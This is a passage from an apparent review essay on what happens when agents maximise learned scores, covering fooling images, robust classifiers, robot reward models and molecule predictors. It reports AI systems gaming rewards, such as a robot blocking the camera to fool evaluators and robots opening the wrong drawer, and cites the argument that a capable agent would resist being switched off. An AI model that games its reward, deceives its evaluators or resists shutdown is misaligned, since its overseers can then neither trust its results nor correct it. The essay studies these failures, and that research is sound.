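*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), by the same three researchers, replaces both reference values. It replaces the contemporary value with the baseline value, which is the value of what happens if nobody deploys an agent. This avoids the difficulty about aircraft, because it doesn't depend on random actions being harmless. It replaces the primordial value with the orthogonal value, the value of a course of events that has nothing to do with the designer's preferences. More exactly, the orthogonal value is the expected value under the probability distribution with the shortest computer program, among those independent of the preferences. The researchers dropped the primordial value because it depended on what an agent with an unrelated goal would actually do, which isn't obvious and shouldn't be part of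 a definition.

Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for some η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

so η measures how much of the distance between the two the agent has lost. Marklund and colleagues calculate both for a small artificial world, a grid of 48 by 48 squares with one spot that people want to be near and one that they want to avoid. People have already moved close to the good spot and are still approaching it, so the baseline value is about 7.8. The orthogonal value is 0, because someone placed without regard to either spot is as likely to be near one as the other. An agent whose performance is 3.9 or less is therefore 0.5-catastrophic.

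No position on that grid would be a catastrophe, so they add an example from the computer game Minecraft, where a player has spent a long time building a city out of blocks. If a short program fills the world with random blocks, or with nothing but air, the city is destroyed. That outcome is much worse than the baseline but far better than the worst case, which they imagine as a city of spider-shaped buildings for a designer who is terrified of spiders. They think the worst case is the wrong comparison because a misaligned agent isn't malicious. The best case is also unsuitable, because an agent can fall well short of it and still do good. High regret, the measure Fluri and colleagues used, could therefore mean either a disaster or a missed opportunity.

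The new definition is clearer, but the earlier bound still depends on the old reference values. The later paper provides a standard for judging such results but doesn't prove a new bound.

### A limit on optimisation

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) model an agent whose idealised training guarantees that its goal passes a test of closeness to human values, and which then optimises the world. They identify conditions on human values and on the test's accuracy under which an agent can pass and still be certain to bring expected human value below a given level once it becomes powerful enough. They too call such a goal η-catastrophic, but their η is that level of value. They conclude that designers should limit optimisation pressure and not rely only on training before deployment.

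Maier and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a more general argument. There is always some gap between what a trained system pursues and what its designer intended, because the training objective doesn't capture everything the designer wants, and the model never satisfies even that objective exactly, since its size, training examples and computing time are limited. Whether strong optimisation turns that gap into harm depends on the tails of the error. Nobody can measure those without a formula for V, so the designer can't predict when further optimisation will start to do harm. Waiting for signs of trouble may not work either, because a capable agent has reason to resist correction, since almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the agent off. Maier and colleagues infer that developers of general-purpose AI need to limit optimisation, which they could do by stopping training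 early or restricting the model's size.

The first steps are sound, but they establish only that a gap exists, and many gaps are harmless. In the example with *x* and *y*, the designer lost almost nothing by using a proxy with slightly wrong weights. Maier and colleagues consider active harm a plausible default because the error could grow along the many dimensions a proxy leaves free, though they concede that the results on tails cover only particular families of distributions. Uncertainty about which case applies is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence for the worst case. It also makes the limit hard to set, because a developer who doesn't know where the breaking point is can't tell whether a proposed limit is low enough to be safe or far lower than necessary.

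Neth suggests a rule that doesn't require this knowledge: maximise the best available proxy, stop when things start getting worse, and look for a better one. The designer needs to know only whether V is rising or falling, not how to measure it. Neth admits that this rule may still be hard to follow because the damage may appear late or come from some other cause, and the agent may not let anyone stop it.

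## Experiments that optimise images against a classifier

The theorems describe what follows from a certain kind of error, but only experiments can show which errors a trained network makes and whether a search finds them. Image classifiers are convenient for this because researchers can search for an image with a very high score and then look at it. These experiments are the closest anyone has come to finding the image that a recogniser would score highest as a paperclip.

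### Climbing the score

Training adjusts a network's constants while the photographs stay the same. Gradient ascent on an image does the reverse: the network stays the same and the picture changes. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. For any such picture, a standard calculation gives the gradient, a list of the same length that shows how fast the score for a chosen class, say "lion", would rise with each number. A program then changes all the numbers slightly, recalculates the gradient and repeats the step many times:

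new picture = old picture + step size × gradient

The method is powerful because thousands of tiny changes can all push the score the same way. Suppose a classifier used the bent-wire formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), but z was a weighted sum of the 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 1 and with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every number by 4/255, which a person would hardly notice, can raise z by 23.6 if each change goes in the direction of its weight. That takes a score from 0.00005 to above 0.99999. Changes of the same size in random directions typically move z by only 0.06, so a classifier can be reliable under random noise and still be easy to mislead. Real networks often behave like weighted sums when the changes are small.

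When the search starts from a real photograph and changes it only slightly, the result is an adversarial example. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a change too small for people to see could make a network label a photograph of a lion as a library. A fooling image doesn't look like anything recognisable, yet a network assigns it to some class with great confidence. Both are false positives. Unlike an adversarial example, though, a fooling image may be far from any ordinary photograph, and an agent that makes things from scratch could easily end up that far away.

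### Fooling images

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for pictures that two neural networks would score highly. LeNet classified handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94%. AlexNet was trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and its top prediction was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs, a respectable error rate at the time.

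Their main method was an evolutionary search, which needs the network's scores but not the gradient. The program stored the best picture found so far for each class. It repeatedly picked a stored picture, altered it at random and had the network score the result. The new picture replaced the stored one in every class where it scored higher. One version of the program altered pixels separately. The other altered a formula that turned each pixel's position into a colour, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder had already used such formulas to breed recognisable pictures by picking the ones they liked, and the researchers hoped that selecting pictures by a network's scores would work as well.

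With LeNet, every run produced unrecognisable "digits" with scores of at least 99.99% in under 50 generations. The pixel-by-pixel search was less successful with AlexNet. Its median score after 20,000 generations was only 21.59%, although in 45 classes it found images resembling television static that scored at least 99%. The formula-based search reached a median of 88.11% after 5,000 generations, similar to the scores of real photographs. Gradient ascent also produced mostly unrecognisable images with scores of 99.99%.

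The patterned pictures did have something to do with their classes. The "starfish" combined the blue of water with the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many repeated one element again and again, and when the researchers deleted some of the copies, the score often fell slightly. Extra copies helped, much as extra bends did under the bent-wire formula. (The researchers entered some of the pictures in a selective art competition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted them.)

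AlexNet had no way to reject a picture. Its 1,000 scores always add up to 1, so a 99% score for "starfish" means only that the picture fits "starfish" far better than the other 999 classes. A paperclip recogniser, by contrast, would have learned from counterexamples. Nguyen and colleagues therefore added a class for fooling images and trained new networks. With LeNet they did this 15 times, until fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, and evolution still found new ones that scored 99.99%. This worked much better with AlexNet, where one round reduced the median score of newly evolved pictures from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new network also put 45 of 70 recognisable Picbreeder pictures into the extra class. It had apparently learned to detect pictures made by that type of formula, which would be little help against a search that made pictures another way.

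Averaging the scores of three different networks didn't prevent them from being fooled either. After 4,000 generations, the evolutionary search had produced pictures with an average score of at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

The researchers attribute this to such a classifier learning only to separate the classes from one another. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy, and a picture deep inside that region can score highly without resembling any of them. Average-case accuracy guarantees don't cover such pictures, because they almost never appear in the training distribution.

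The experiment doesn't show that these fooling images outscore real photographs. Near the top of the scale, there is little room for one image to outscore another. If a photograph of a starfish and an orange pattern both score 99.99%, a search will return whichever it reaches first, so the result depends on how the search works as well as on what the network has learned.

### Classifiers that resist small changes

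Adversarial training makes a classifier less sensitive to small changes. Ordinary training reduces the loss, a measure of error, on each photograph as it stands. Adversarial training first looks for the small change that makes the loss as large as possible, and then adjusts the constants to reduce the loss on the altered photograph. It minimises the average, over all the examples, of

the largest value of loss(x + δ, label) for any small δ

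where x is the photograph and δ is the change. A network gains little from relying on faint patterns under this regime, because the search for δ would simply reverse them. Researchers call such classifiers robust.

Maximising the scores of robust classifiers gives very different results. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained one on ImageNet and used it to make pictures of each class. They started with a blurred random picture that had the same average pixel values and correlations between pixels as photographs of the class. They then raised the class score by gradient ascent, keeping the picture within a fixed distance of its starting point. This produced varied, fairly realistic pictures of the right objects.

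The classifier that produced Santurkar and colleagues' images was right about only 45% of photographs, whereas the AlexNet that produced static was right about 57%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is evidently a poor guide to what maximising a classifier's score will produce. The two searches also differed, since Santurkar and colleagues started from a helpful blurry image and stayed near it, but the classifier's training matters too. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) likewise describes how maximising a class score gives meaningful features with a robust classifier but imperceptible, meaningless changes with an ordinary one.

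A similar problem arose in measuring the pictures' quality. On the Inception Score, which is higher when another network classifies the pictures confidently, the robust classifier's pictures got 259, against 233 for BigGAN, the leading image generator of the time. But on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a set of pictures with real photographs and for which lower is better, they got 36.0 against BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the pictures' Inception Score was inflated because they were in effect adversarial examples, which often mislead networks other than the one they were made for.

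Robust training doesn't guarantee that a network learns the intended concept. If the task is too easy, a classifier can succeed by using the background. The researchers found this in some robust classifiers trained only to tell horses from zebras, and maximising the "zebra" score in such a case changes the horse very little.

### Searching from coarse to fine

Changing the search can also produce natural-looking pictures, even with a network without adversarial training. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (Fort and Whitaker, 2025) used CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP turns a picture and a phrase into two lists of 512 numbers, and the score measures how closely the lists point in the same direction. Maximising this score pixel by pixel produces noise.

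Fort and Whitaker instead built each picture as a sum of layers. The coarsest layer is a single coloured square stretched over the whole picture, and the finest has 224 by 224 pixels. Their program adjusts all the layers together. A change to the coarsest layer affects every pixel, so the search can quickly raise the score through large shapes and broad areas of colour, and needs less fine noise. At each step the program also makes 32 copies of the picture, shifts each at random and adds some noise, then averages the gradients over these copies and three CLIP networks. After 100 steps, which take seconds, it produces recognisable pictures of volcanoes and winter streets.

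To find out which parts of the method made the images look natural, the researchers tested it with parts removed. Plain pixel search gave typical adversarial noise. Adding random shifts, noise and several networks, but no layers, produced some structure in an image that was still incoherent. Only the full method gave a natural-looking image. The researchers also had to discourage a few shortcuts, one of which was writing the requested words in the picture. A picture containing the word "volcano" is a false positive for "volcano", so they subtracted points for similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". This is the same kind of patch that failed in the heroin story, though here it seems to have been enough.

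This is good evidence that CLIP had learned a great deal about what volcanoes look like, and that the noise from plain pixel search is a poor guide to how much a network has learned. But the network is unchanged, so the noise images that were false positives before would still score highly. Fort and Whitaker found natural pictures because they wanted them and designed the search to produce them. An agent that cared only about the score would have no reason to prefer layers to pixels unless layers were quicker.

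### Where people and robust classifiers disagree

Recognisable pictures don't show that a classifier's boundaries between categories match people's. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four of the best robust ImageNet classifiers. Their accuracy was 71.0% to 79.7% on a sample of ordinary photographs, and 42.2% to 62.3% under a strong attack that could change each colour value by up to 4 parts in 255.

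Tal Golan, one of the researchers, and his colleagues had earlier looked for digits and small pictures on which two robust networks disagreed. They changed the pixels directly and often got pictures that nobody could recognise, so robust training doesn't rule out fooling images. But Reznik and colleagues think such pictures are a weak test of boundaries, because networks learn to tell objects from other objects rather than from nonsense. They therefore made their pictures with BigGAN, which turns a list of numbers into an object-like image.

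Each image was made using two classifiers and two classes, such as "lion" and "garbage truck". An evolutionary search adjusted 128 numbers that control the image's details and two that control the mixture of the classes. Its goal was an image to which the first classifier gave a high probability of being a lion and the second a high probability of being a garbage truck. Six pairs of classifiers, 56 ordered pairs of classes and three images for each combination gave 1,008 images.

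Sixty people then judged 168 pictures each, so that every picture was judged ten times. They chose between the two classes and said whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. The table below shows how often different predictions matched an individual participant's choice.

| Prediction from | Pictures | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four classifiers | Made with that classifier | 48.6–51.3% |
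| Each of the four classifiers | Made with two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| Each of 17 other robust classifiers | All | 60.7–73.2% |
| Majority of the other nine participants | All | 85.9% |

The first row is weaker evidence against the classifiers than it looks, because its four figures have to average 50%. The two classifiers behind each picture always disagree, so exactly one of them matches whichever class a participant picks. The experiment could still have shown that one classifier was much closer to people than the rest, but it didn't. In a simulation where the participants' choices followed one classifier's probabilities, that classifier agreed with them about 86% of the time, so a classifier with human boundaries would have stood out. Even on pictures where all ten participants agreed, the four classifiers matched them between 45.3% and 54.5% of the time. Two of the classifiers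 did correspond weakly with people on a finer measure that took confidence into account.

The last two rows of the table are better evidence of a general mismatch, because the 17 classifiers played no part in making the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual participant 67.3% of the time, while two participants agreed 81.3% of the time. Classifiers that resisted attacks better did not agree with people noticeably more often. Reznik and colleagues explain this by noting that adversarial training directly controls a classifier's behaviour only very near the training photographs.

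These pictures are a severe test, so the percentages don't indicate how often a robust classifier would be wrong about ordinary ones. Participants also had to choose one of two classes, so all ten might have called a picture a lion even if none of them would have done so unprompted. More importantly, the search selected pictures on which classifiers disagreed, whereas an agent maximising the "lion" score would select for that score alone, whether or not a second classifier labelled the picture a garbage truck. A classifier can have its boundary in the wrong place and still give its highest scores to real lions, and the recognisable pictures that Santurkar and colleagues obtained suggest that robust classifiers sometimes come close to this.

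### The argument from faces

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace argues that the success of machine learning with images is a reason to worry less about learned goals. She is responding to Yudkowsky's claim that human value is fragile, which he illustrates with a machine that learns everything people value except their dislike of boredom, and fills the future with endless repetitions of a single excellent moment. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look like a face, yet programs that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She once saw a generated face made of neon green goo, but expects that developers could make such errors very rare. An adult writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, much as a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose. Grace suggests that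 a system that learned values as well as current systems learn faces might carry them out better than she does.

Critics replied that her pictures, which came from a face generator, were the wrong comparison. A face generator turns random numbers into a picture, and its training makes the pictures resemble the photographs it learned from. It therefore produces typical faces, not the most face-like image possible. Similarly, a machine that can produce any number of typical essays is little help to someone who wants to write a superb one. To find the most face-like image, one would search for the picture that gets the highest score from a network that rates how face-like pictures are. The critics expected the result to look barely human. They thought this was the relevant comparison because an agent that chooses outcomes by their score is also searching for the highest score.

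Defenders of the analogy answered that nobody uses the models this way. People who want a picture of a face sample one from a generator. One defender even set all of a generator's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, and got a perfectly ordinary face. (As another commenter noted, the most probable input need not give the most probable picture.)

The critics were right about ordinary classifiers under plain pixel search, as the fooling images show, but not about robust classifiers or the layered search. The defenders correctly described how most people make pictures of faces, but they overstated the point, because developers sometimes optimise learned scores. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* uses a classifier's gradient to steer a generator, and RLHF trains language models to raise a reward model's score. In both cases something usually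 limits the search, such as the generator's tendency to produce realistic pictures or a KL penalty. The remaining disagreement is about whether a capable agent would be similarly limited, or whether it would maximise its learned concept at all, which Turner doubts.

Grace's argument is strongest against omitted values. Learning from many examples seems to protect well against leaving out something as prominent as a nose or boredom. It protects less well against a wrong boundary, because a network can include every feature of a face and still give high scores to things that aren't faces. Grace is also right that a learned concept needn't be perfect, since people's values differ and the differences are mostly tolerable. But people disagree moderately about many things, while a classifier that agrees with people on nearly every photograph can be completely wrong about static.

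Faces may be too easy an example, because people recognise them almost perfectly and so can label them reliably and notice a bad picture at once. People are much worse at telling whether a complicated plan will turn out well. But human recognition may be less secure than it seems. Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion by the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte that each person's visual system may have its own adversarial examples, which remain hidden because nobody can run this kind of search against an individual brain.

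### From pictures to objects

A program that edits pixels can produce any image, but an agent that makes paperclips has to bend real wire, which a camera then photographs. The 150,528 numbers can no longer vary independently, because light, perspective and the properties of steel connect them. Many fooling images probably correspond to no object that anyone could build. The camera's position also varies a little, which disrupts patterns that depend on exact pixel values. The random shifts and noise in *Direct Ascent Synthesis* had a similar effect, but when used without the layers they removed only some of the nonsense.

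A physical agent can easily regain control of the pixels by printing a picture and holding it in front of the camera. Nguyen and colleagues worried that someone might use fooling images this way against a security camera with face recognition. The agent wouldn't even need a fooling image, since a photograph of a real paperclip would score just as well, though it couldn't hold paper together either. Closing this loophole takes a recogniser that checks more than a picture, for instance by weighing the object or testing its grip, and each check adds another boundary that the designers must draw accurately.

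The number of attempts needed is a more serious obstacle. Evolutionary search works without the gradient, so an agent wouldn't need to know how the recogniser works, but it would need to test many candidates. Reznik and colleagues allowed up to 500 generations of 22 candidates, or 11,000 pictures, for each run. Making 11,000 prototypes would take far more time and material than scoring 11,000 pictures, and somebody would probably notice. An agent with a good simulator could do most of the testing there, although it might then find designs that exploit mistakes in the simulator and fail when built.

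The image experiments also leave out the saving in metal that led the agent to make powder in the steel example. A fooling image takes no less material than a picture of a lion, so a pixel search would favour it only if it were easier to find. If false positives take fewer resources to make than real paperclips, an agent could drift towards them even when the two score the same. If they take more, perhaps because wire with thirty bends takes longer to make, the agent could keep making ordinary paperclips.

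## Experiments in which a learned recogniser guides robots or the design of molecules

Several research groups have trained robots to move real or simulated objects in ways that raise a learned recogniser's score, and chemists have searched for molecules that raise such a score. In both fields, researchers can compare the score with a separate check on the result.

### Goal classifiers

A robot that learns by trial and error needs a reward, so something has to detect when it has succeeded. Engineers have done this by fitting accelerometers to doors and pointing thermal cameras at liquids, but each new task needs new equipment. A goal classifier is a network that detects success from the robot's camera images instead. To teach a robot to push a mug onto a coaster, the user takes a few dozen photographs of the mug on the coaster, and the network learns to distinguish them from pictures of the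 unfinished task. The robot's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to success. The reward is −6.9 at a probability of 0.001, −2.3 at 0.1 and 0 at 1, so it can rise as the robot approaches the goal, long before the robot reaches it.

The pictures of unfinished work are the weak point, since there are far more ways to fail than to succeed. If engineers collect failures by letting the arm move at random, most of the pictures will show the mug where it started. The network might then separate the two groups by whether the arm is stretched out over the table, and the robot would learn to stretch out its arm. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) describe how robots exploit classifiers by reaching states unlike any in the training pictures. They conclude that engineers can prevent this in advance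 only by supplying failures from every part of the space the robot could reach.

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, had found a way to collect the relevant failures automatically. Their method, VICE, starts from the user's examples of success and repeats three steps:

1. The robot practises, and the program records the states it visits.
2. The program trains the classifier to tell the user's examples from the recorded states.
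3. The robot adjusts its policy to raise the new score.

A robot that discovers a false positive visits that state often, so the state is included among the next round's failures and loses its high score. Successes are also recorded as failures, but they still score higher than real failures. With equal numbers of examples and recorded states, the best possible classifier gives a state the score a/(a + b), where *a* is the state's share of the user's examples and *b* its share of the recorded states. Suppose every example shows the mug on the coaster. If the robot achieves this 10% of the time, a mug on the coaster scores 1/1.1, or 0.91, and once the robot always succeeds, it scores 0.5. A mug beside the coaster never appears among the examples, so it scores 0 throughout.

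Fu and colleagues tested VICE in simulation against an ordinary classifier whose examples of failure came from random movement. A four-legged "ant" that started 3 metres from its goal finished an average of 2.71 metres away with the ordinary classifier and 0.64 metres away with VICE. In a variant where the ant had to reach the goal only once, the ordinary classifier left it 3.93 metres away, further than it had started. VICE even did better than an exact reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside it, which left the ant 1.61 metres away. The exact reward gives an untrained ant no guidance until it happens to reach the goal, whereas a learned score can rise gradually as the ant gets closer.

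### Asking about the best-looking state

VICE needed between 500 and 10,000 examples of success in these tests. A network given only a few can memorise them and reject any new success that looks slightly different. Singh and colleagues therefore had the program show the user, at regular intervals, the state that had scored highest since the last question and ask whether the robot had succeeded. If the user says yes, the program adds the state to the examples. Asking about the states on which the classifier was least certain worked less well. High-scoring states are the ones worth checking, because a robot that seeks high scores can exploit only those.

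Tests of the methods on a real robot arm used 80 examples of success per task and between 25 and 75 questions, which covered less than half a per cent of the robot's steps. Training took between 90 minutes and four hours. The table gives success rates over ten trials.

| Task | Ordinary classifier | VICE | Questions only | VICE with questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a mug onto a coaster | 0% | 0% | 60% | 100% |
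| Drape a cloth over a box | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Put a book on a shelf | 0% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

False positives may not explain all the zeros for the ordinary classifier. In a simulated version of the experiment, where the robot had to open a door, an exact reward for success also failed in nearly every run, presumably because it gave the robot too little guidance. The right-hand column is more informative because it shows that a robot can optimise a learned concept and still do what its designers wanted, provided the designers keep correcting the concept where the robot is exploiting it.

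These corrections resemble the patching in the heroin story, where every ban led to a near-copy of the banned plan, but here a few dozen were enough. The arm had only a table, a few objects and at most 25,000 steps of practice, so few near-copies were available to it. Nguyen and colleagues' image search had far more options, and retraining LeNet on the fooling images it found didn't stop it from finding more.

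Questions also help only if the person answers them correctly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots on people's judgements about pairs of short clips. OpenAI's post about this work, *learning from human preferences*, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the camera and the object, which tricked the evaluators into thinking it was holding it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. The learned concept could have matched the labels perfectly and still been wrong, because the labels were wrong. Singh and colleagues' questions would have made things worse, since a mistaken "yes" adds a false positive to the examples of success.

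### Vision-language models as judges

Goal classifiers of this kind need new examples for every task. Researchers now often use a vision-language model instead, a network trained on large collections of pictures and text that can judge a video against a written instruction. Its training data is far broader than a classifier's 80 photographs, but a robot can still exploit its errors. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a robot learning to assemble a nut. The model's predicted reward rose during training because of false positives, but the robot never completed the task.

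*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is by comparing the progress a model reported, or perceived success, with true success. The robots began with random movements and practised 40 tasks, nearly all in simulation, with a model's judgement as the only reward. With GPT-5 as the judge, robots reached a 50% success rate on 7 tasks, and with Gemini 3 Pro they did so on 5. Both models failed mainly by reporting high progress on tasks the robot hadn't done. Typical mistakes included missing a brief event, misreading a partly hidden object and giving credit for an object that was only close to the right place.

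Robots trained with Schroeder and colleagues' own model, SOLE-R1, reached 50% success on 24 tasks. When the model failed, it more often recognised that the robot hadn't succeeded but gave a reward too flat or noisy for the robot to improve. Schroeder and colleagues had trained it on videos of both good and bad performances, and made some of the bad ones by playing part of a good video backwards. A version trained only on expert videos was much easier to exploit. This benefit from training a judge on realistic failures agrees with the results for VICE. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro both date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best judges available now.

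In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) also created artificial failures. They took videos of robots completing a task and changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to put it on a shelf. The training set also included videos cut off before the end. On a scale from 1 to 5, the smaller of their two models had an average error of 0.845 when trained with these artificial failures and 1.450 when trained without them.

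The larger model had an average error of 0.665, the lowest of the 22 models they tested. They then used it to train a real robot that already had some skill, and ran 20 trials for each of two tasks. The robot's success rate at moving a toy monkey rose from 5% to 50%, and at opening a drawer from 10% to 80%. With a person giving the rewards, the figures were 75% and 90%. With Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, whose average error was 0.906, they were only 10% and 45%. (In Schroeder and colleagues' experiments, where robots started from random movements, the RoboReward model did badly on most tasks, possibly because it judges only whole attempts and a beginner's attempts are nearly all hopeless.)

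In a separate set of simulations, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the robots it trained. This is evidence that accuracy is some guide to how well a reward model will work when optimised, even though the robots' behaviour changes during training. However, the comparison covers only how often the robots succeeded, not what they did when they failed.

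### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using Robometer, a recent vision-language reward model, to supply the reward. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which it opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. Robots trained for equally long with an exact reward improved their success rate by 13.9 points and opened the wrong drawer hardly more often than before. The larger reward model from Lee and colleagues had the same effect as Robometer.

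The researchers then ran the trained policies on a physical robot, with 120 trials for each row of this table.

| Reward used in training | Opened the right drawer | Failed by opening the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Exact reward | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer, with other objects put back | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer would have passed the usual checks, but it could barely distinguish opening the right drawer from opening the wrong one. The robot succeeded more often after training, and before training a randomly chosen success had an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen failure. But most failures were clumsy attempts that achieved nothing, which are easy to recognise. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, the chance was only 54%. After the instruction was changed to name the upper drawer, Robometer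 still preferred videos in which the robot had opened the middle one. It had apparently learned what opening a drawer looks like but not which drawer the instruction meant.

In this experiment, the false positives became more common even though they scored slightly below the successes (0.61 on average against 0.64), because the average over all attempts was only 0.32. Luo and colleagues explain the increase with the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies the probability of each outcome by e^(U/β). Under weak optimisation, an outcome becomes more common if it scores above the average of the outcomes it can replace, even if it scores below the successes. The bent-wire formula, by contrast, did harm because the tangle outscored every real paperclip.

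Suppose, as a simplification, that every attempt scores the average for its type, which is about 0.18 for clumsy failures. With β = 0.5, the best policy raises successes from 17% to 30% and wrong drawers from 14% to 23%. With β = 0.1, the figures are 61% and 37%. The small difference between the average scores for successes (0.64) and wrong drawers (0.61) has a large effect only under much stronger optimisation, and at β = 0.01 wrong drawers fall to 4%. Real scores vary within each type, so strong optimisation can instead increase wrong drawers if they receive the very highest scores. This happened in a smaller experiment, where a program chose among 24 fixed patterns of noise that the policy turned into movements. Under one training method, the program settled on the highest-scoring patterns, wrong drawers came to dominate, and the success rate fell.

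The account also led to correct predictions in a second task, where the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block and ignore a decoy. The untrained policy picked a cube by its position, so when it stacked the decoy, it usually left the right cube unstacked. Robometer gave higher scores to one of the positions. The researchers predicted trouble in only one of three arrangements, the one with the decoy in the higher-scoring position. Training raised the rate of decoy stacking from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and reduced it from 18% to zero in the other two.

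This suggests running the starting policy, labelling its attempts, and checking whether any kind of failure scores higher than the outcomes it could replace. The test took between 120 and 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, and gave the right answer in all nine of the researchers' studies, although they made two of those predictions after training. But it can only detect kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of. The researchers counted wrong drawers because they were looking for them, and they would not have noticed a kind of failure they had not listed.

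The last row of the table shows their repair. After each simulated attempt, a program returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and Robometer scores the new picture. The upper drawer starts partly open and is returned to that position before scoring, so the robot gains little by pulling it further. The average score for wrong-drawer attempts fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new average of 0.27 for all attempts. In the stacking task, the repair reduced decoy stacks to zero and raised success from 19% to 82%. Training less aggressively could not replace the repair, because wrong-drawer attempts increased steadily as the policy moved further from its starting point. The repair works only where a program can rearrange the scene, though policies trained this way in simulation kept the benefit on the physical robot.

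The failures in these experiments are less strange than a molecular smiley face. The robot's false positive is an ordinary action performed on the wrong object, and the starting policy already produced it in one attempt out of seven. A learned boundary can therefore fail close to the training examples, at levels of optimisation that engineers already use, even while performance on the intended task improves.

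### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward contains no error, as an experiment with the computer game CoinRun showed. In each level, a character starts at the left end, avoids obstacles and collects a single coin at the right end (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). The coin is the only source of reward, and the game detects its collection exactly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on such levels and then moved the coin (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). The agent generally ignored the coin and ran competently to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fit the training levels equally well, and the agent had learned the second goal.

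*CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but this is weak evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin. A program that ran and jumped to the right at random collected it in 55.50%, because the coin is often in the way. The trained agent's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training examples largely fixed the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with training coins scattered over the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere. This is encouraging because the training examples covered only a small part of each level.

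CoinRun is good evidence that examples can leave a goal undecided, but we learn little from it about maximisation. The agent that ran past the coin was following a habit rather than searching for whatever scored highest. The result also shows a limit on what better goal classifiers can achieve. Even a classifier with no false positives could train a robot that pursues something else, if that other thing always accompanied success in training.

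### Two predictors for one molecule

Chemists who design drugs often use a network, trained on molecules that laboratories have already tested, to predict whether a new molecule will act on a particular protein. A second program, the generator, proposes molecules and then makes more like those that score highest. Making and testing a molecule takes much longer than scoring it, so the generator can go through many rounds before a laboratory tests any of its proposals.

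In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) devised a check that needs no laboratory. They divided the tested molecules into two halves and trained three predictors. The first learned from one half and guided the generator. The second, the model control, learned from the same half but with different random choices during training. The third, the data control, learned from the other half. The generator did not use the controls' scores. If it were finding active molecules, all three predictors should have given them high scores.

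Instead, the guiding predictor gave the new molecules high scores, while the controls gave them much lower ones. The model control was trained on the same molecules as the guiding predictor, so any gap between those two must come from chance differences in training. A larger gap between the guiding predictor and the data control would point to peculiarities of the half of the data used to train the guiding predictor. Many people took the result as a warning that generators exploit predictors.

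Langevin and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, reproduced this failure for three proteins, using three different generators and ten runs of each, but disputed the explanation. They compared the predictors on slightly enlarged versions of the original collections, which no generator had optimised, and found that the scores from the guiding predictor and the data control already differed there. The molecules that the guiding predictor rated highest in a separate test set also showed a bias in how closely they resembled each half of the data. They concluded that the fault lay with the predictors, not the generators. When they used data on another protein, or a redesigned predictor for one of the original three, the new molecules scored highly with both the guiding predictor and the controls.

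The objection is sound for the generators, but it doesn't remove the problem of maximising a learned score. Picking the top 5% from an existing collection is itself a search for high scores, so by the optimizer's curse the guiding predictor will tend to overrate the molecules picked, and a control with independent errors will tend to score them lower. Such a gap needn't mean that the generator has produced anything strange. It would be more worrying if the control scores began to fall as the search continued, because further optimisation would then be making the molecules worse.

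The successful repairs matter as much as the original failure because they show that a generator can strongly optimise a predictor's score while the controls still agree with the predictor, if the predictor and its data are good enough. But the controls are also learned recognisers, so they may share the guiding predictor's mistakes about how a molecule would behave in a test tube.

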